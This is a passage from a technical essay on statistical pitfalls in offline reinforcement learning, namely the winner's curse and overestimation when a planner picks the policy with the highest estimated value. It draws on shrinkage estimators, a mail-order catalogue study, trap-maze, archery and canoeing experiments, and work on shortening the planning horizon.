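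In offline selection, the candidates with uncertain estimates are usually those with poor coverage. They take actions that the earlier policy rarely took, so the batch has little evidence about the consequences. Choosing the highest estimate therefore tends to favour these candidates. Some of their departures from past practice are real improvements, but the estimate alone isn't enough to identify them.

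The same thing happens inside algorithms that learn a policy, which take a maximum over actions at every update.

### Shrinking the estimates towards a common value

To correct the overestimation, Smith and Winkler propose treating each estimate as a noisy measurement, combining it with a prior distribution for the true values, and ranking the options by their posterior means.

In the simplest case, the true values follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the estimate for policy i has an independent normal error with standard deviation sᵢ. The posterior mean is then

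m + bᵢ(v̂ᵢ − m), where bᵢ = τ² / (τ² + sᵢ²)

The factor bᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks the estimate towards m, hardly at all if the estimate is precise and almost completely if it is very uncertain.

Suppose that policies of a certain kind have values around 10 with a standard deviation of 1. One candidate has an estimate of 15 with a standard error of 5, and another has an estimate of 12 with a standard error of 1. Shrinkage toward 10 leaves the first estimate with 1/26 of its original distance from 10 and the second with half, which lowers them to 10.19 and 11. The second candidate now ranks higher. If the standard errors had been equal, shrinkage would have lowered both estimates without changing their order. Shrinkage can therefore correct the winner's estimate in either case, but it improves the choice of policy only when the standard errors differ.

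This removes the expected disappointment because the posterior mean is the expected true value given all the estimates. The analyst chooses using only those estimates, so knowing which option won adds no information, and the winner's true value equals its posterior mean on average.

*SAGE* (2026), a paper on improving language model prompts, shows how strong the adjustment can be. Its appendix describes the unadjusted cumulative gain of 29.4% as optimistically biased. The tested variants improved results by 1.02% on average, and their true effects had an estimated standard deviation of 1.88%, while the typical measurement error was 3.05%. These figures give a bᵢ of about 0.28, so a variant that measured 8% better would have an adjusted estimate of only about 2.9%.

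### What shrinkage assumes

The guarantee holds only if the prior correctly describes how the true values vary. Ben-Haim asks where an analyst is supposed to get these probability distributions. One answer is to estimate m and τ from the options themselves, as *SAGE* does, but this requires enough options and a reason to regard them as similar. In *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, Senn (2008) examined the puzzling result that Bayesian conclusions seem not to change when the treatments are selected for being the most extreme. He found that the conclusions depend on the choice of prior to a degree he calls "disturbing".

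Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, raise the same concern about large online experiments at Meta. Simulations in the 2026 version of the paper support it. When the prior matched the true distribution of effects, ordinary shrinkage remained accurate however noisy the measurements were. When the true effects were much larger than the prior mean, it pulled the estimates down too far and became less accurate, while the uncorrected estimates improved. The paper's own method, which lets the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments, did better than no correction throughout the tested range, though ordinary shrinkage did better still when the true effects were small.

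Ben-Haim suggests a method in which the analyst chooses a minimum acceptable value c instead of a prior. The analyst then prefers the option that can tolerate the largest error, in units of its own uncertainty, before falling below c, which means ranking by (v̂ᵢ − c)/sᵢ. With c = 9, the precise candidate above scores 3 and the uncertain one 1.2. If c is raised above 11.25, the uncertain candidate ranks higher because its wider spread gives it a better chance of reaching c.

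Both methods need a correct value for sᵢ, which is hard to get when the batch contains no catastrophe. In the running example, a batch of ten with no catastrophe gives an estimate of 20 and a calculated standard deviation of zero. The shrinkage factor is then 1, so the most inflated estimate stays at 20, while more realistic estimates from batches that include a catastrophe shrink. In Ben-Haim's ranking, the same policy gets an infinite score for any c below 20. A Dirichlet prior on the catastrophe rate avoids this problem, but the result then depends heavily on that prior.

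### A mail-order firm's existing policy

A mail-order firm's records let researchers measure the error from choosing the highest estimate separately from ordinary evaluation error. The fullest account is a 2007 article by Mannor and colleagues, which divides the histories of 1.72 million customers of the firm's women's clothing division into 164 million observations, each covering one customer over one mailing period. The firm mailed catalogues 133 times in about six years, and each catalogue cost about 65 cents to mail.

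Three customer measures define the state, and each has four levels, so there are 4³ = 64 states. The reward is the customer's purchases in the period less the mailing cost. The article computes a policy's value in each state, using a discount factor of 0.98 per period, and takes the plain average over the 64 states.

To evaluate the firm's existing policy, Mannor and colleagues divided the data at random into 250 subsamples of about 657,000 observations and estimated a separate model from each. They treated the model estimated from all the data as the truth, which gave the policy a true value of $28.54 per customer. The 250 estimates averaged $28.65 with a standard deviation of $0.97, and 95% of them fell between $26.59 and $30.49. The 11-cent difference between the average and the true value was not statistically significant, so for someone with a single subsample, the spread of the estimates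 is a greater concern than their bias.

A standard deviation of $0.97 is 3.4% of the value, well below the 6.4% given earlier for segments of about the same size. The higher figure comes from the 2004 conference version of the study, which kept each customer's whole history in one segment. The journal article instead sampled separate observations to satisfy the Markov assumption. Records of the same customer tend to be similar, so they contain less independent information, which may explain part of the difference. An analyst with complete histories of relatively few customers will probably see a spread closer to the larger figure.

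### The formula for the bias of a fixed policy

The bias formula applied earlier to a single catastrophe has a general form, with terms up to the second order in the errors of the estimated model:

E[V̂] − V ≈ γ²XQV + γXB, where X = (I − γP)⁻¹

The entry Xₖᵢ is the expected discounted number of visits to state i by a run that starts in state k. The matrix Q combines these visits with the errors in the transition probabilities:

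Qᵢⱼ = Σₖ cov(P̂ᵢⱼ, P̂ᵢₖ) Xₖᵢ

The covariance describes how errors in the estimated probabilities of moving from state i to states j and k vary together. Multiplying by Xₖᵢ weights each error by how often the policy returns to state i and reuses the same wrong probabilities. If the policy never returns to a state, Q is zero, as in the earlier example of a route that crosses each ledge once. Multiplying Q by V converts the errors into value, and the X in front adds up their effect on every possible starting state.

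The vector B covers errors in rewards that go together with errors in transition probabilities. If a purchase both brings in money and moves the customer to another state, a sample with too many purchases overstates both. For a policy with one fixed action per state,

Bᵢ = Σⱼ Σₖ Rᵢⱼ cov(P̂ᵢⱼ, P̂ᵢₖ) Xₖᵢ

where Rᵢⱼ is the expected reward for a move from state i to state j.

These covariances, and therefore the bias, shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of records, while the standard deviation of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. So for a fixed policy and a reasonably large sample, the bias is small compared with the standard deviation.

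The mail-order data mostly agree. In subsamples of about 1.6 million observations, the average size of the bias was 0.42% of the value at γ = 0.98, and the standard deviation was 3.33%. At γ = 0.996, these rose to 2.38% and 5.26%. A companion formula for the variance also gave good error bars at γ = 0.98, where 95.5% of the estimates were within two calculated standard deviations of the true value. At γ = 0.996 this fell to 92.2%, which Mannor and colleagues attribute to the terms they left out.

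### Policies optimized on part of the records

These formulas do not apply directly to a policy found by searching for the highest estimated value in the same data. The search tends to select actions with inflated estimates, so the estimated probabilities and rewards for the resulting policy are no longer unbiased.

To measure this effect, Mannor and colleagues estimated a model from a random part of the data, the calibration sample, and used policy iteration to find the best policy in that model. Policy iteration alternates between evaluating a policy and switching to actions with higher estimated value. They then estimated the same policy's value from the remaining data, the validation sample. The validation sample did not influence which policy was chosen, so a systematic gap between the two estimates measures the overestimation caused by searching for the best policy.

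With 1% of the data used for calibration, about 1.6 million observations, the calibration estimate was too high by an average of about 6.3% of the optimal value. The optimal value was $33.59 per customer, so the gap was about $2.12. The best policy was worth $5.05 more than the firm's existing policy, so the overestimate was about 42% of the largest possible improvement. An error of that size could easily have misled a manager deciding whether the new policy justified the cost of switching.

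Two actions in each of 64 states allow 2⁶⁴ policies, but the overestimation was only a little over two standard deviations, judging by how much estimates for the existing policy varied across samples of the same size. Picking the highest estimate among about fifty equally good policies with independent errors would produce the same overestimation. The effective number of alternatives was presumably so much smaller than 2⁶⁴ because policies that differ in a few states share most of their errors and many others are clearly worse.

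With 20% of the data for calibration, both the overestimation and the loss from choosing a worse policy were smaller. Each row averages 100 random splits and gives percentages of the optimal value:

| Discount factor | Overestimation from the search | Loss from a worse policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.19% | 0.64% |
| 0.9 | 1.66% | 0.84% |
| 0.95 | 1.83% | 0.96% |
| 0.98 | 1.59% | 0.87% |
| 0.996 | 0.42% | 0.38% |

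At γ = 0.98, these percentages are about 53 cents and 29 cents per customer. The overestimation fell by a factor of four from 6.3% with the smaller sample. Under the square-root rule, twenty times as much data should reduce it by a similar factor, √20 ≈ 4.5. (The article puts the larger sample at roughly eight million observations, but 20% of 164 million is about 33 million.) Unlike the bias for a fixed policy, the overestimation from the search did not grow steadily with the discount factor.

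The loss in the last column is the regret from using the policy found in the calibration sample. Mannor and colleagues warn that their method tends to understate this loss, because the data used to evaluate the chosen policy also helped determine the optimum. Evaluating a policy on separate data corrects the inflated value estimate, but the analyst still has the worse policy. Mannor and colleagues offer no solution to this problem and consider a general one unlikely, because the calibration data do not contain enough information to identify the best policy.

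The firm's data were also unusually favourable. The formulas require at least one record of every action in every state, and in the 250 subsamples each possible transition had about 1,400 records on average. The analysis treats unseen transitions as impossible, so its figures leave out the overestimation caused by a catastrophe missing from the data. Checking against separate data does not help if the catastrophe is missing there too. Even with 10,000 records of a state, the average in those subsamples, there is a 37% chance that a transition with probability 1 in 10,000 never appears. Missing such a transition matters little to a firm that risks 65 cents on each mailing, but it could be serious for the operator of a gas turbine.

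## Why short routes past dangerous states look best

A planner is a program that searches an estimated model for the policy with the highest value. Discounting makes it favour policies that reach a reward quickly, and the quickest route may run close to a hazard. If the batch contains no accident there, nothing in the estimated model gives a longer, safer route a higher value.

### A maze with a trap

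In *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, Dearden, Friedman and Andre (1999) tested learning programs on a maze with 18 states. The agent gets a reward of 1 each time it collects a flag and delivers it to a goal, and then it starts again. One square is a trap, and entering it gives a reward of −10. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and slips sideways with probability 0.1.

Hans used the same maze with a loss of 2.1 instead of 10. His text gives the probability of a sideways slip as 0.2, but his figure caption gives 0.1. The lower number is probably right, since it matches the original maze and both the text and caption of *Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, a book chapter that also describes the maze. Slips to the left and right are equally likely, so an agent moving past the trap falls in with probability 0.05.

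According to Hans, the best policy keeps away from the trap: the agent carries the flag back to the starting square, then goes two squares down and two right to the goal. The shortest path from the flag to the goal passes close to the trap. If the batch contains no accidental step into the trap from the square to its left, the planner chooses the shortest path and gives it a higher estimated value than the more careful policy, which is actually better.

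Small batches often include no falls into the trap. The maze has 18 states and four actions, which makes 72 state-action pairs. Hans's smallest batches for this maze held 300 random moves, or about four per pair, and four moves past the trap have an 81% chance of including no fall. Each state also records whether the agent is carrying the flag, so under plain counting, a fall without the flag adds nothing to the estimated risk of making the same move with it.

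### One delivery by two routes

A simplified case with a single delivery shows the size of the effect. With γ = 0.975, as in Hans's ranking experiments, a reward that arrives after k steps is worth γᵏ. A safe route that takes eight steps and always succeeds is therefore worth 0.975⁸ ≈ 0.817.

A short route takes four steps. On the third step the agent falls into the trap with probability p, which costs 2.1 and ends the run. The other steps always succeed. The value of the short route is

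V = (1 − p)γ⁴ − 2.1pγ³ = 0.904 − 2.850p

With p = 0.05 this comes to 0.761, so the safe route is better by about 0.055.

Suppose the batch has ten records of the step past the trap. About 60% of such batches contain no fall. In those batches, the short route's estimated value is 0.904, and the planner wrongly chooses it. A single fall raises the estimated risk to 0.1 and lowers the estimated value to 0.619, so the planner takes the safe route.

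The estimates for the short route still average exactly 0.761, the true value, because the agent passes the trap only once, which makes the value linear in p. But whenever the planner chooses the short route, its estimate is too high by 0.143. In the other 40% of batches, the estimate averages 0.549, which is far too low. These low estimates balance the high ones in the average but don't affect what the agent does. Checking each route's estimator for bias separately would therefore not reveal the problem.

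A missed hazard on the long route would do much less harm. Suppose the eight-step route had the unrecorded hazard and the four-step route were safe. The estimates would be 0.817 for the long route and 0.904 for the short one, so the planner would correctly choose the short route. An unrecorded hazard changes the decision only if the route would look best without the hazard, and discounting favors short routes.

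### How many records it takes

The two routes are equally good when 0.904 − 2.850p = 0.817, which gives p = 0.031. If the risk of a fall is above this level of about 3%, the detour is better. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, an analyst would need about 97 visits without a fall to rule out a higher risk with 95% confidence.

More records reduce the error rate, but not steadily:

| Visits to the step past the trap | Chance of wrongly choosing the short route |
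|---|---|
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 32 | 19% |
| 33 | 50% |
| 50 | 28% |
| 100 | 26% |
| 200 | 12% |
| 500 | 2% |

The jump between 32 and 33 visits occurs because a single fall no longer keeps the estimated risk above the break-even point. One fall in 32 visits gives an estimate of 3.1%, just above break-even, so the planner takes the detour, while one fall in 33 gives 3.0%, just below it, so the planner takes the short route. With 33 or more visits, a batch can therefore mislead the planner even if it contains a fall. Batches of 50 visits contain two or three falls on average, but 28% of them contain one or none.

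### When the preference disappears or reverses

For γ close to 1, the break-even risk is roughly

p ≈ d(1 − γ) / (1 + L)

where d is the number of steps saved and L is the loss in the trap. With the numbers above, each step saved justifies an extra risk of about 0.8 percentage points. The next table changes one number at a time and keeps the true risk at 5%:

| Change | True value, short route | True value, safe route | Break-even risk | Wrong choice, 10 visits | Wrong choice, 50 visits |
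|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.761 | 0.817 | 3.1% | 60% | 28% |
| γ = 0.99 | 0.811 | 0.923 | 1.3% | 60% | 8% |
| γ = 0.95 | 0.684 | 0.663 | 5.8% | 40% | 46% |
| γ = 0.9 | 0.547 | 0.430 | 10.3% | 9% | 4% |
| Safe route of 5 steps | 0.761 | 0.881 | 0.8% | 60% | 8% |
| Safe route of 10 steps | 0.761 | 0.776 | 4.5% | 60% | 54% |
| Safe route of 12 steps | 0.761 | 0.738 | 5.8% | 40% | 46% |
| Loss of 0.5 | 0.835 | 0.817 | 6.4% | 40% | 24% |
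| Loss of 10 | 0.395 | 0.817 | 0.9% | 60% | 8% |

In four of these rows (γ = 0.95, γ = 0.9, the 12-step detour and the loss of 0.5), the short route is better, but the planner wrongly chooses the detour when the batch happens to contain too many falls. Limited data can thus make a planner too cautious as well as too bold. The same happens if the trap is less likely than assumed. With a true risk of 2% and the original values for everything else, the short route is better by 0.030, but 18% of batches with ten visits contain a fall and lead the planner to choose the detour.

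Without discounting (γ = 1), a batch with no falls gives both routes an estimate of 1. This overestimates the short route, whose true value is 0.845, but the planner does not favour it because the estimates are equal. Any discounting makes the short route's estimate higher. At γ = 0.99, its advantage in a batch with no falls is small, but the planner chooses that route just as often as at γ = 0.975, and the mistake loses twice as much value.

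If the batch contains no falls, the size of the loss doesn't affect the short route's estimate, which is 0.904 whether the loss is 2.1, 10 or 1,000. With ten visits, the planner therefore chooses the short route equally often for any loss of 1 or more, but the regret from choosing it rises from 0.055 with a loss of 2.1 to 0.42 with a loss of 10. Once the batch contains a fall, a larger loss helps the planner avoid the short route, which explains the lower error rate with 50 visits.

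Repeated deliveries change the comparison more than any of these. If the agent returns to the start after each delivery and each fall, the short route allows about twice as many deliveries. Its true value is then 8.00, against 4.45 for the safe route. The estimate from a clean batch would still be too high, at 9.38, but the planner would be right to choose the short route. Deliveries repeat in Hans's maze too, so whether the detour is better there depends on the length of the whole circuit as well as the risk and the loss. Hans reports that the detour is better.

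### The border phenomenon

The simplified maze has one short cut past one hazard. If it had five separate short cuts like this, each with its own ten records, there would be a 99% chance that at least one had no harm in its records. *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (2017) likewise warns that a drastic error about a single transition can make a whole policy useless.

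Schneegass, Udluft and Martinetz (2008), in *Uncertainty Propagation for Quality Assurance in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a more general version, which they call the border phenomenon. Operators collect most of their data where the plant already runs well, so the states around this region have few records. Many of these states are bad on average but can occasionally give a high reward. If there are enough of them, a few will have given a high reward in the batch, and the planner will steer towards those states.

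Hans's archery problem shows how this happens without any difference in path length. The target is a grid of 25 squares. The chance of a hit is 0.5 in the centre and between 0.06 and 0.28 in the 16 edge squares. If the batch has one shot from each edge square, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them hit. When one does, plain counting estimates the chance of a hit from that square at 100%, and the planner sends the archer there.

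More data can make this problem worse at first. If the batch has one shot from each of only four edge squares, each with a true chance of 0.17, the probability of at least one misleading hit is 53%, compared with 95% for all sixteen. In Hans's experiments, the policies that ignored uncertainty stopped improving as the batch grew and then got worse. He attributes this to larger batches having more shots from the edge. The batch needed many more observations before it had enough shots from each edge square to correct the estimates.

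The results in Schneegass and colleagues are less clear on this point. In a version of the problem where the archer's moves always succeed, the average reward was 0.35 with 100 observations, 0.32 with 500, 0.35 with 1,000 and 0.44 with 2,500, out of a possible 0.5. The dip of 0.03 at 500 observations could be chance, given only 50 trials. When the moves sometimes went astray, the average reward rose steadily from 0.14 to 0.27 as the batch grew, still below the possible 0.31.

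They also point out that the border generally grows with the number of dimensions. In a grid with five levels per dimension, 64% of the cells lie on the edge in two dimensions and 87% in four, though the edge of a grid is not necessarily the edge of the data. Schneegass and colleagues divided the states of a gas turbine into a four-dimensional grid with four, five or six levels per dimension. They assumed that the border phenomenon occurs in the turbine and did not test for it separately. The assumption is plausible because operators keep the turbine within a narrow range.

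Hans extends the idea to any rarely visited state that can bring a high reward but is bad on average, such as the water just above the waterfall in his canoeing problem. The river data are misleading because they record no fall, whereas the archery data are misleading because they record a lucky hit. The trap in the maze is like the river case. When Hans ranked policies for the maze by their estimated values, poor ones tended to rank highest.

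### Planning over a shorter horizon

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) found in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that when a model comes from limited data, planning with a lower discount factor than the true one often produces a better policy. So a planner with limited data should not necessarily look further ahead, even though discounting favours the short route.

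The problem's own discount factor determines a policy's true value. The planner uses a separate discount factor, here called g, and a lower g means a shorter planning horizon. When g = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so if the rewards are known and there are no ties, only one policy can be optimal, whatever the transition probabilities are. As g rises, the set of policies that could be optimal under some transition probabilities never shrinks. With ten states and two actions, it eventually contains at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies, provided that the best available reward is not the same in every state.

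A lower g therefore leaves fewer policies for errors in the model to choose among. It works against overfitting in the same way as using a simpler model in ordinary statistics. The cost is that the planner undervalues distant rewards. Jiang and colleagues put both effects into one bound. If rewards lie between 0 and R and the batch has n records of each action in each state, then with probability at least 1 − δ the regret in any state is at most

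(γ − g)R / [(1 − γ)(1 − g)] + [2R / (1 − g)²] × √[ln(2|S||A|N/δ) / 2n]

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and N is the number of policies that could be optimal at g. The first term is the loss from planning less far ahead, and it falls to zero as g approaches γ. The second term is the loss from errors in the model. It grows with g and shrinks with more data, so the best g rises as the batch grows.

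The bound shows the direction of these effects better than their size. For a problem as large as the maze, with g = γ = 0.975, δ = 0.05 and N = 1, the second term exceeds the highest possible policy value until the data contain about 25,000 records of every action in every state.

Experiments give firmer support. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99, and estimated models from 5 to 50 short runs of random actions. The planning discount factor that gave the lowest regret averaged between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. Similarly, in a search program that samples possible futures from an accurate simulator, they found that an intermediate search depth worked best and that the best depth increased with the number of samples.

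In the trap example, however, a shorter horizon leads to more wrong choices. Suppose the planner uses g = 0.9 while the true discount factor stays at 0.975. Its break-even risk rises from 3.1% to 10.3%. It now takes the short route even when the batch has one fall in ten, so it makes the wrong choice in 91% of batches instead of 60%. More data would not correct this, because the planner would take the short route even with the correct risk estimate of 5%.

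The two findings are compatible because a short planning horizon and a short path are different things. Lowering g reduces the influence of uncertain predictions about the distant future, which helps when errors are spread over many transitions. In the random MDPs, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each action can lead to five of the ten states, so an agent rarely has to wait long for a good reward. In the maze the reward is several steps away, and the error that matters concerns a hazard close at hand. Lowering g there reduces the value of the delivery at the end of the detour and does nothing to add the missing fall to the model. (Some methods that reweight recorded episodes also favour short ones, but for a statistical reason unrelated to discounting.)

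An analyst could try to choose g by testing it on held-out data. Jiang and colleagues did this in the same random MDPs using cross-validation, repeatedly planning on one part of the batch and evaluating on another. They came close to the best fixed setting for each batch size. They warn that a short-sighted policy may look good in a model estimated from a small validation set, because such a model has less randomness than the real problem.

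The loss from planning over a short horizon also varies between problems when the model is accurate. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari identify features of the rewards and transitions that limit this loss. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets the horizon separately for each state, using a learned estimate of how much the model's errors accumulate around it. This made policy learning more efficient in the paper's experiments. It would probably not help with a fixed batch that contains no falls, since the model's predictions beside the trap would match every record there.

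## Experiments that ranked policies without running them

Ranking policies by estimated value helps only if the top-ranked policies actually perform better than the rest. Hans tested this on three small problems, in experiments he and two colleagues first published in 2011. He knew each problem's true transition probabilities, so he could run every candidate policy afterwards and compare its performance with its rank.

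### Making and ranking the candidates

For each candidate, Hans collected a batch of observations by taking random actions, estimated a model from the batch, and computed the policy with the highest value in that model. He produced 25 candidates this way, each from a separate batch of the same size, using a discount factor of 0.975. The batch size was 300, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 observations.

He scored each of the 25 policies by averaging its estimated value over all states, then ranked them by score. To measure a policy's true quality, he ran it 100 times for 1,000 steps in the real problem and took the mean reward per step. He repeated the whole procedure 400 times for each batch size, so each result covers 10,000 policies.

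The scores and the true performances are on different scales. With γ = 0.975, a reward of r at every step has a value of r/(1 − 0.975) = 40r, so a policy that receives 0.5 at every step has a value of 20.

The results give the mean true performance of the policy ranked first, of the top two, and so on up to all 25. The mean over all 25 is the expected performance of a policy picked at random. If the ranking works, the mean falls as lower-ranked policies are included. A rising mean indicates that the ranking has put worse policies first.

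### Archery

In the archery problem, the best policy is to keep the aim at the centre of the target and shoot every time, which earns 0.5 per step on average.

With 300 observations, the top-ranked policy earned 0.43 per step on average, against 0.39 for a random pick. Ranking by estimated value therefore closed a little over a third of the gap between a random pick and the best possible policy. The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. All performances in this problem lie between 0 and 0.5, so their standard deviation is at most 0.25, and the mean of 400 top-ranked policies has a standard error of at most 0.0125.

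Hans also ranked the same policies by a score that lowers uncertain estimates, and the policy ranked first then earned 0.48. So the batches contained enough information for a better choice, but the plain estimates did not use it. (In the version of archery that Schneegass and colleagues tested with unreliable moves, no policy can earn more than 0.31. There, a shot can also turn into an accidental move, which apparently doesn't happen in the later version.)

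With 500 observations, the advantage over a random pick was smaller. With 1,000 and 2,000, ranking by estimated value selected poor policies. Hans again attributes this to lucky hits at the edge of the target.

For the batches of 2,000 observations, he grouped the policies by true performance and plotted the estimated values in each group. The estimates for the best group, which earned more than 0.45 per step, covered the same range as those for the worst group, which earned 0.2 or less. The plots run up to 30, although no archery policy is truly worth more than 20. The worst group also seems to have been small, since its plot has a scale of 40 policies per bar, compared with 1,000 for the best group. Ranking by estimated value apparently picked out a small minority of bad policies.

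### Canoeing above a waterfall

In the canoeing problem, the canoeist can drift one unit downstream, hold his position or paddle back one unit at each step, and his reward for the step equals his distance from the top of the river. After a fall on a river 20 units long, he would need about 19 steps to drift from the top back to within one unit of the edge, and he would collect about 190 less reward over those steps than if he had stayed near the edge.

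Here, ranking by estimated value did worse than picking at random. With 2,000 observations, most candidates were nearly optimal, but Hans found that poor policies were still selected because the estimates for a few of them were too high. His chart spans only 12 to 15 units of reward per step, so the loss was probably moderate.

Random noise in the estimates can't explain this result. A ranking based on pure noise would do as well as a random pick, so the estimates must have tended to be higher for worse policies. If each estimate is the true value plus an error, v̂ = v + e, the covariance between estimated and true values is

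Cov(v̂, v) = Var(v) + Cov(e, v)

This is negative only if worse policies have larger positive errors, by enough to outweigh their lower true values. The canoeing problem creates such errors when the batch happens to contain too few falls near the edge. The planner then sends the canoeist closer to the waterfall, which makes the policy worse, and the missing falls also raise the policy's estimated value.

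### The maze with a trap

In the maze, ranking policies by estimated value again consistently put poor ones first, at every batch size from 300 to 2,000. Hans attributes this to the short route past the trap, which looks best when the batch contains no falls into it.

The short route may not be the whole explanation. The scale of his chart goes down to −0.3 per step, and a policy that averaged close to that would have to enter the trap, where it loses 2.1, about once every seven steps. On a short route, the agent has a 5% chance of slipping each time it passes the trap, so slips are much too rare to cause such a loss.

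Another possible cause is the treatment of actions missing from the batch. Hans used a Dirichlet prior with α = 0.01 for every possible next state. If the batch has no record of an action in some state, the estimated model makes all 18 states of the maze equally likely to come next, including those where the agent already has the flag. If the action itself brings no reward, its estimated value is 0.975 times the average value of all the states, so the planner chooses it wherever the recorded actions have lower estimated values. The maze has 72 state-action pairs, and 300 random steps could easily miss some of them, especially in states where the agent is carrying the flag.

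He does not report how often his policies chose untried actions. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, from the same research group at Siemens, later tested a related algorithm with a Dirichlet prior in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022). They found that its policies could choose actions that never appeared in the data, and that excluding these actions wherever possible greatly improved the results.

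### Why more data can make the choice worse

The first few shots from each edge square are the most misleading, so a larger batch can lead the planner to a worse policy. Ranking strengthens this effect, as a simplified version of the archery problem shows. Suppose that every batch gives the correct chance of a hit from the centre, 0.5, and that the true chance from each of the 16 edge squares is 0.17. The planner shoots from an edge square if more than half of the recorded shots from there were hits. Its policy then also has a higher estimated value than a policy that shoots from the centre. The next table compares a random pick with the top-ranked of 25 policies from separate batches:

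| Recorded shots from the edge | Chance that a random pick shoots from the edge | Chance that the top-ranked policy does |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 1 shot from one square | 17% | 99% |
| 1 from every square | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 5 from every square | 46% | nearly 100% |
| 10 from every square | 4% | 66% |
| 20 from every square | 0.2% | 5% |

Both chances rise and then fall, but the one in the last column rises sooner and falls later. If a share q of the policies have badly inflated estimates, a random pick is one of them with probability q, while the top-ranked of m policies is one with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ. With m = 25 and q = 5%, that probability is 72%. More data can therefore improve nearly all of the candidates and still leave the top-ranked one poor, as happened in the canoeing problem with 2,000 observations. The probability also grows with the number of candidates.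 If q is only 1%, it is 22% with 25 candidates and 63% with 100.

The simplified version does not explain why ranking helped in archery with 300 observations. One plausible reason is that some small batches contain few hits of any kind, so the planner produces a poor policy with a low estimated value. Ranking would correctly put such policies near the bottom. In larger batches this failure becomes rare, and the remaining differences between the estimates come increasingly from lucky hits.

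The ranking experiments stop at 2,000 observations, so they show the decline in archery but no recovery. The recovery must eventually come if the batch keeps growing and every action keeps appearing in it, because the estimated probabilities then converge to the true ones.

### Limits of the design

All three problems have features that make value estimates misleading. Two have a hazard close to a reward, and Schneegass and colleagues used archery to demonstrate the border phenomenon. Hans did not include a problem without such features, so his results show that ranking by estimated value can fail badly, but not how often it fails in ordinary problems. The results are also little evidence about larger problems, since the maze has only 18 states and archery has 25.

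The data also came from random exploration, whereas in industry a competent operator usually produces the records. An operator's records could make overestimating a risky policy more likely, because operators avoid dangerous settings, but they would also contain more evidence about policies close to the operator's own.

In each comparison, one algorithm produced all the candidate policies from batches of equal size. With 2,000 observations in the canoeing problem, most of the policies were about equally good, so even small errors in the estimates could change their ranking. A company comparing its current controller with two very different designs might get a more reliable ranking from equally accurate estimates.

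The score itself may also have caused some misrankings. It weights all states equally, including those the policy hardly reaches, whereas true performance depends on the states the policy visits. If the score weighted each state by how often the policy visits it in the long run, it would equal 40 times the average reward per step whenever the model was correct. Equal weighting breaks this relation, so even perfect estimates could put two similar policies in the wrong order. Hans says the unweighted average worked well as an alternative to an average over starting states, but he does not compare the two directly.

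The most important limitation is that each policy was scored on the batch that produced it, so the search had already inflated the score, as in the mail-order study. Scores from different batches are also not directly comparable. Suppose two batches both lead to the policy of shooting from the centre, and each contains 20 shots from there. The estimated chance of a hit then has a standard deviation of 0.11, or 4.5 in value. Two identical policies could easily score 17 and 23, and the second would appear much better in the ranking.

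Hans concedes that it would usually be better to combine all these batches and estimate a single model. In the simplified archery problem, suppose that each of the 25 batches has one shot from every edge square. Ranking the 25 policies almost certainly selects one that shoots from the edge. A planner using the combined data, with 25 shots from every edge square, would have only about a 0.1% chance of shooting from the edge. He considers policy selection more relevant to problems with continuous states, where repeatedly training a neural network on one dataset can produce policies of very different quality.

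### Comparing policies on one shared batch

Offline policy selection usually compares several candidates using one batch. A shared batch removes one source of error in these experiments, because identical policies get identical scores and errors in shared parts of the model largely cancel. It also leaves fewer chances for a lucky record. In the simplified archery problem with ten shots from each edge square, a single batch is misleading 4% of the time, while at least one of 25 separate batches is misleading 66% of the time. The experiments therefore probably overstate how often ranking by estimated value would fail on a shared batch.

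If the shared batch is misleading, however, ranking by estimated value cannot correct the mistake. The policy that is optimal in the estimated model has, by definition, the highest estimated value. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) calls the search for this policy "Basic RL". If this policy is a candidate and is scored with the same model as the others, it always ranks first or ties for first.

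Experiments on learning can therefore serve as evidence about ranking. Whenever another policy from the same batch actually performs better than the Basic RL policy, the estimates have ranked the two in the wrong order. Schneegass and colleagues provide such a case in the version of archery with reliable moves. From 1,000 observations, the policy with the highest estimated value earned 0.35 on average, and a more cautious policy earned 0.45. With 100 observations, the same degree of caution lowered the average from 0.35 to 0.17, so choosing by estimated value would usually have been right.

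*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) likewise reports earlier findings that methods designed to improve safely on the policy that produced the data perform better on average than Basic RL. Scholl and colleagues later showed that the paper's safety proof fails, but this does not affect the comparison of average performance.

Two other papers describe the same weakness in general terms. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) warns that estimation errors can cause policies to be ranked in the wrong order. *Pessimistic Model Selection for Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that choosing among policies trained on one batch by highest estimate leads to overfitting, particularly when the batch has few records of some states and actions.

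Nobody appears to have repeated the three ranking experiments in their original form. The closest later test is in *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty*, which ranked policies on shared datasets for a two-armed bandit, a problem with one state and two actions, and for Reacher, a simulated robot arm. The method estimates a probability distribution for each policy's true value rather than a single number. It then draws many possible sets of true values, tries every ordering of the policies, and keeps the one that does best on average on the user's chosen measure. Ranking policies by their mean estimates could do much worse.

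An example with three policies shows why the measure matters. Suppose A is known to be worth 10 and B 9.9, while C has an expected value of 9 with a standard deviation of 3. If an analyst can try two policies and keep the better one, ranking by the mean selects A and B, and the better of them is worth 10. Trying A and C is worth 10.76 on average, because C may turn out to be much better than A, and the analyst can keep A if it doesn't.

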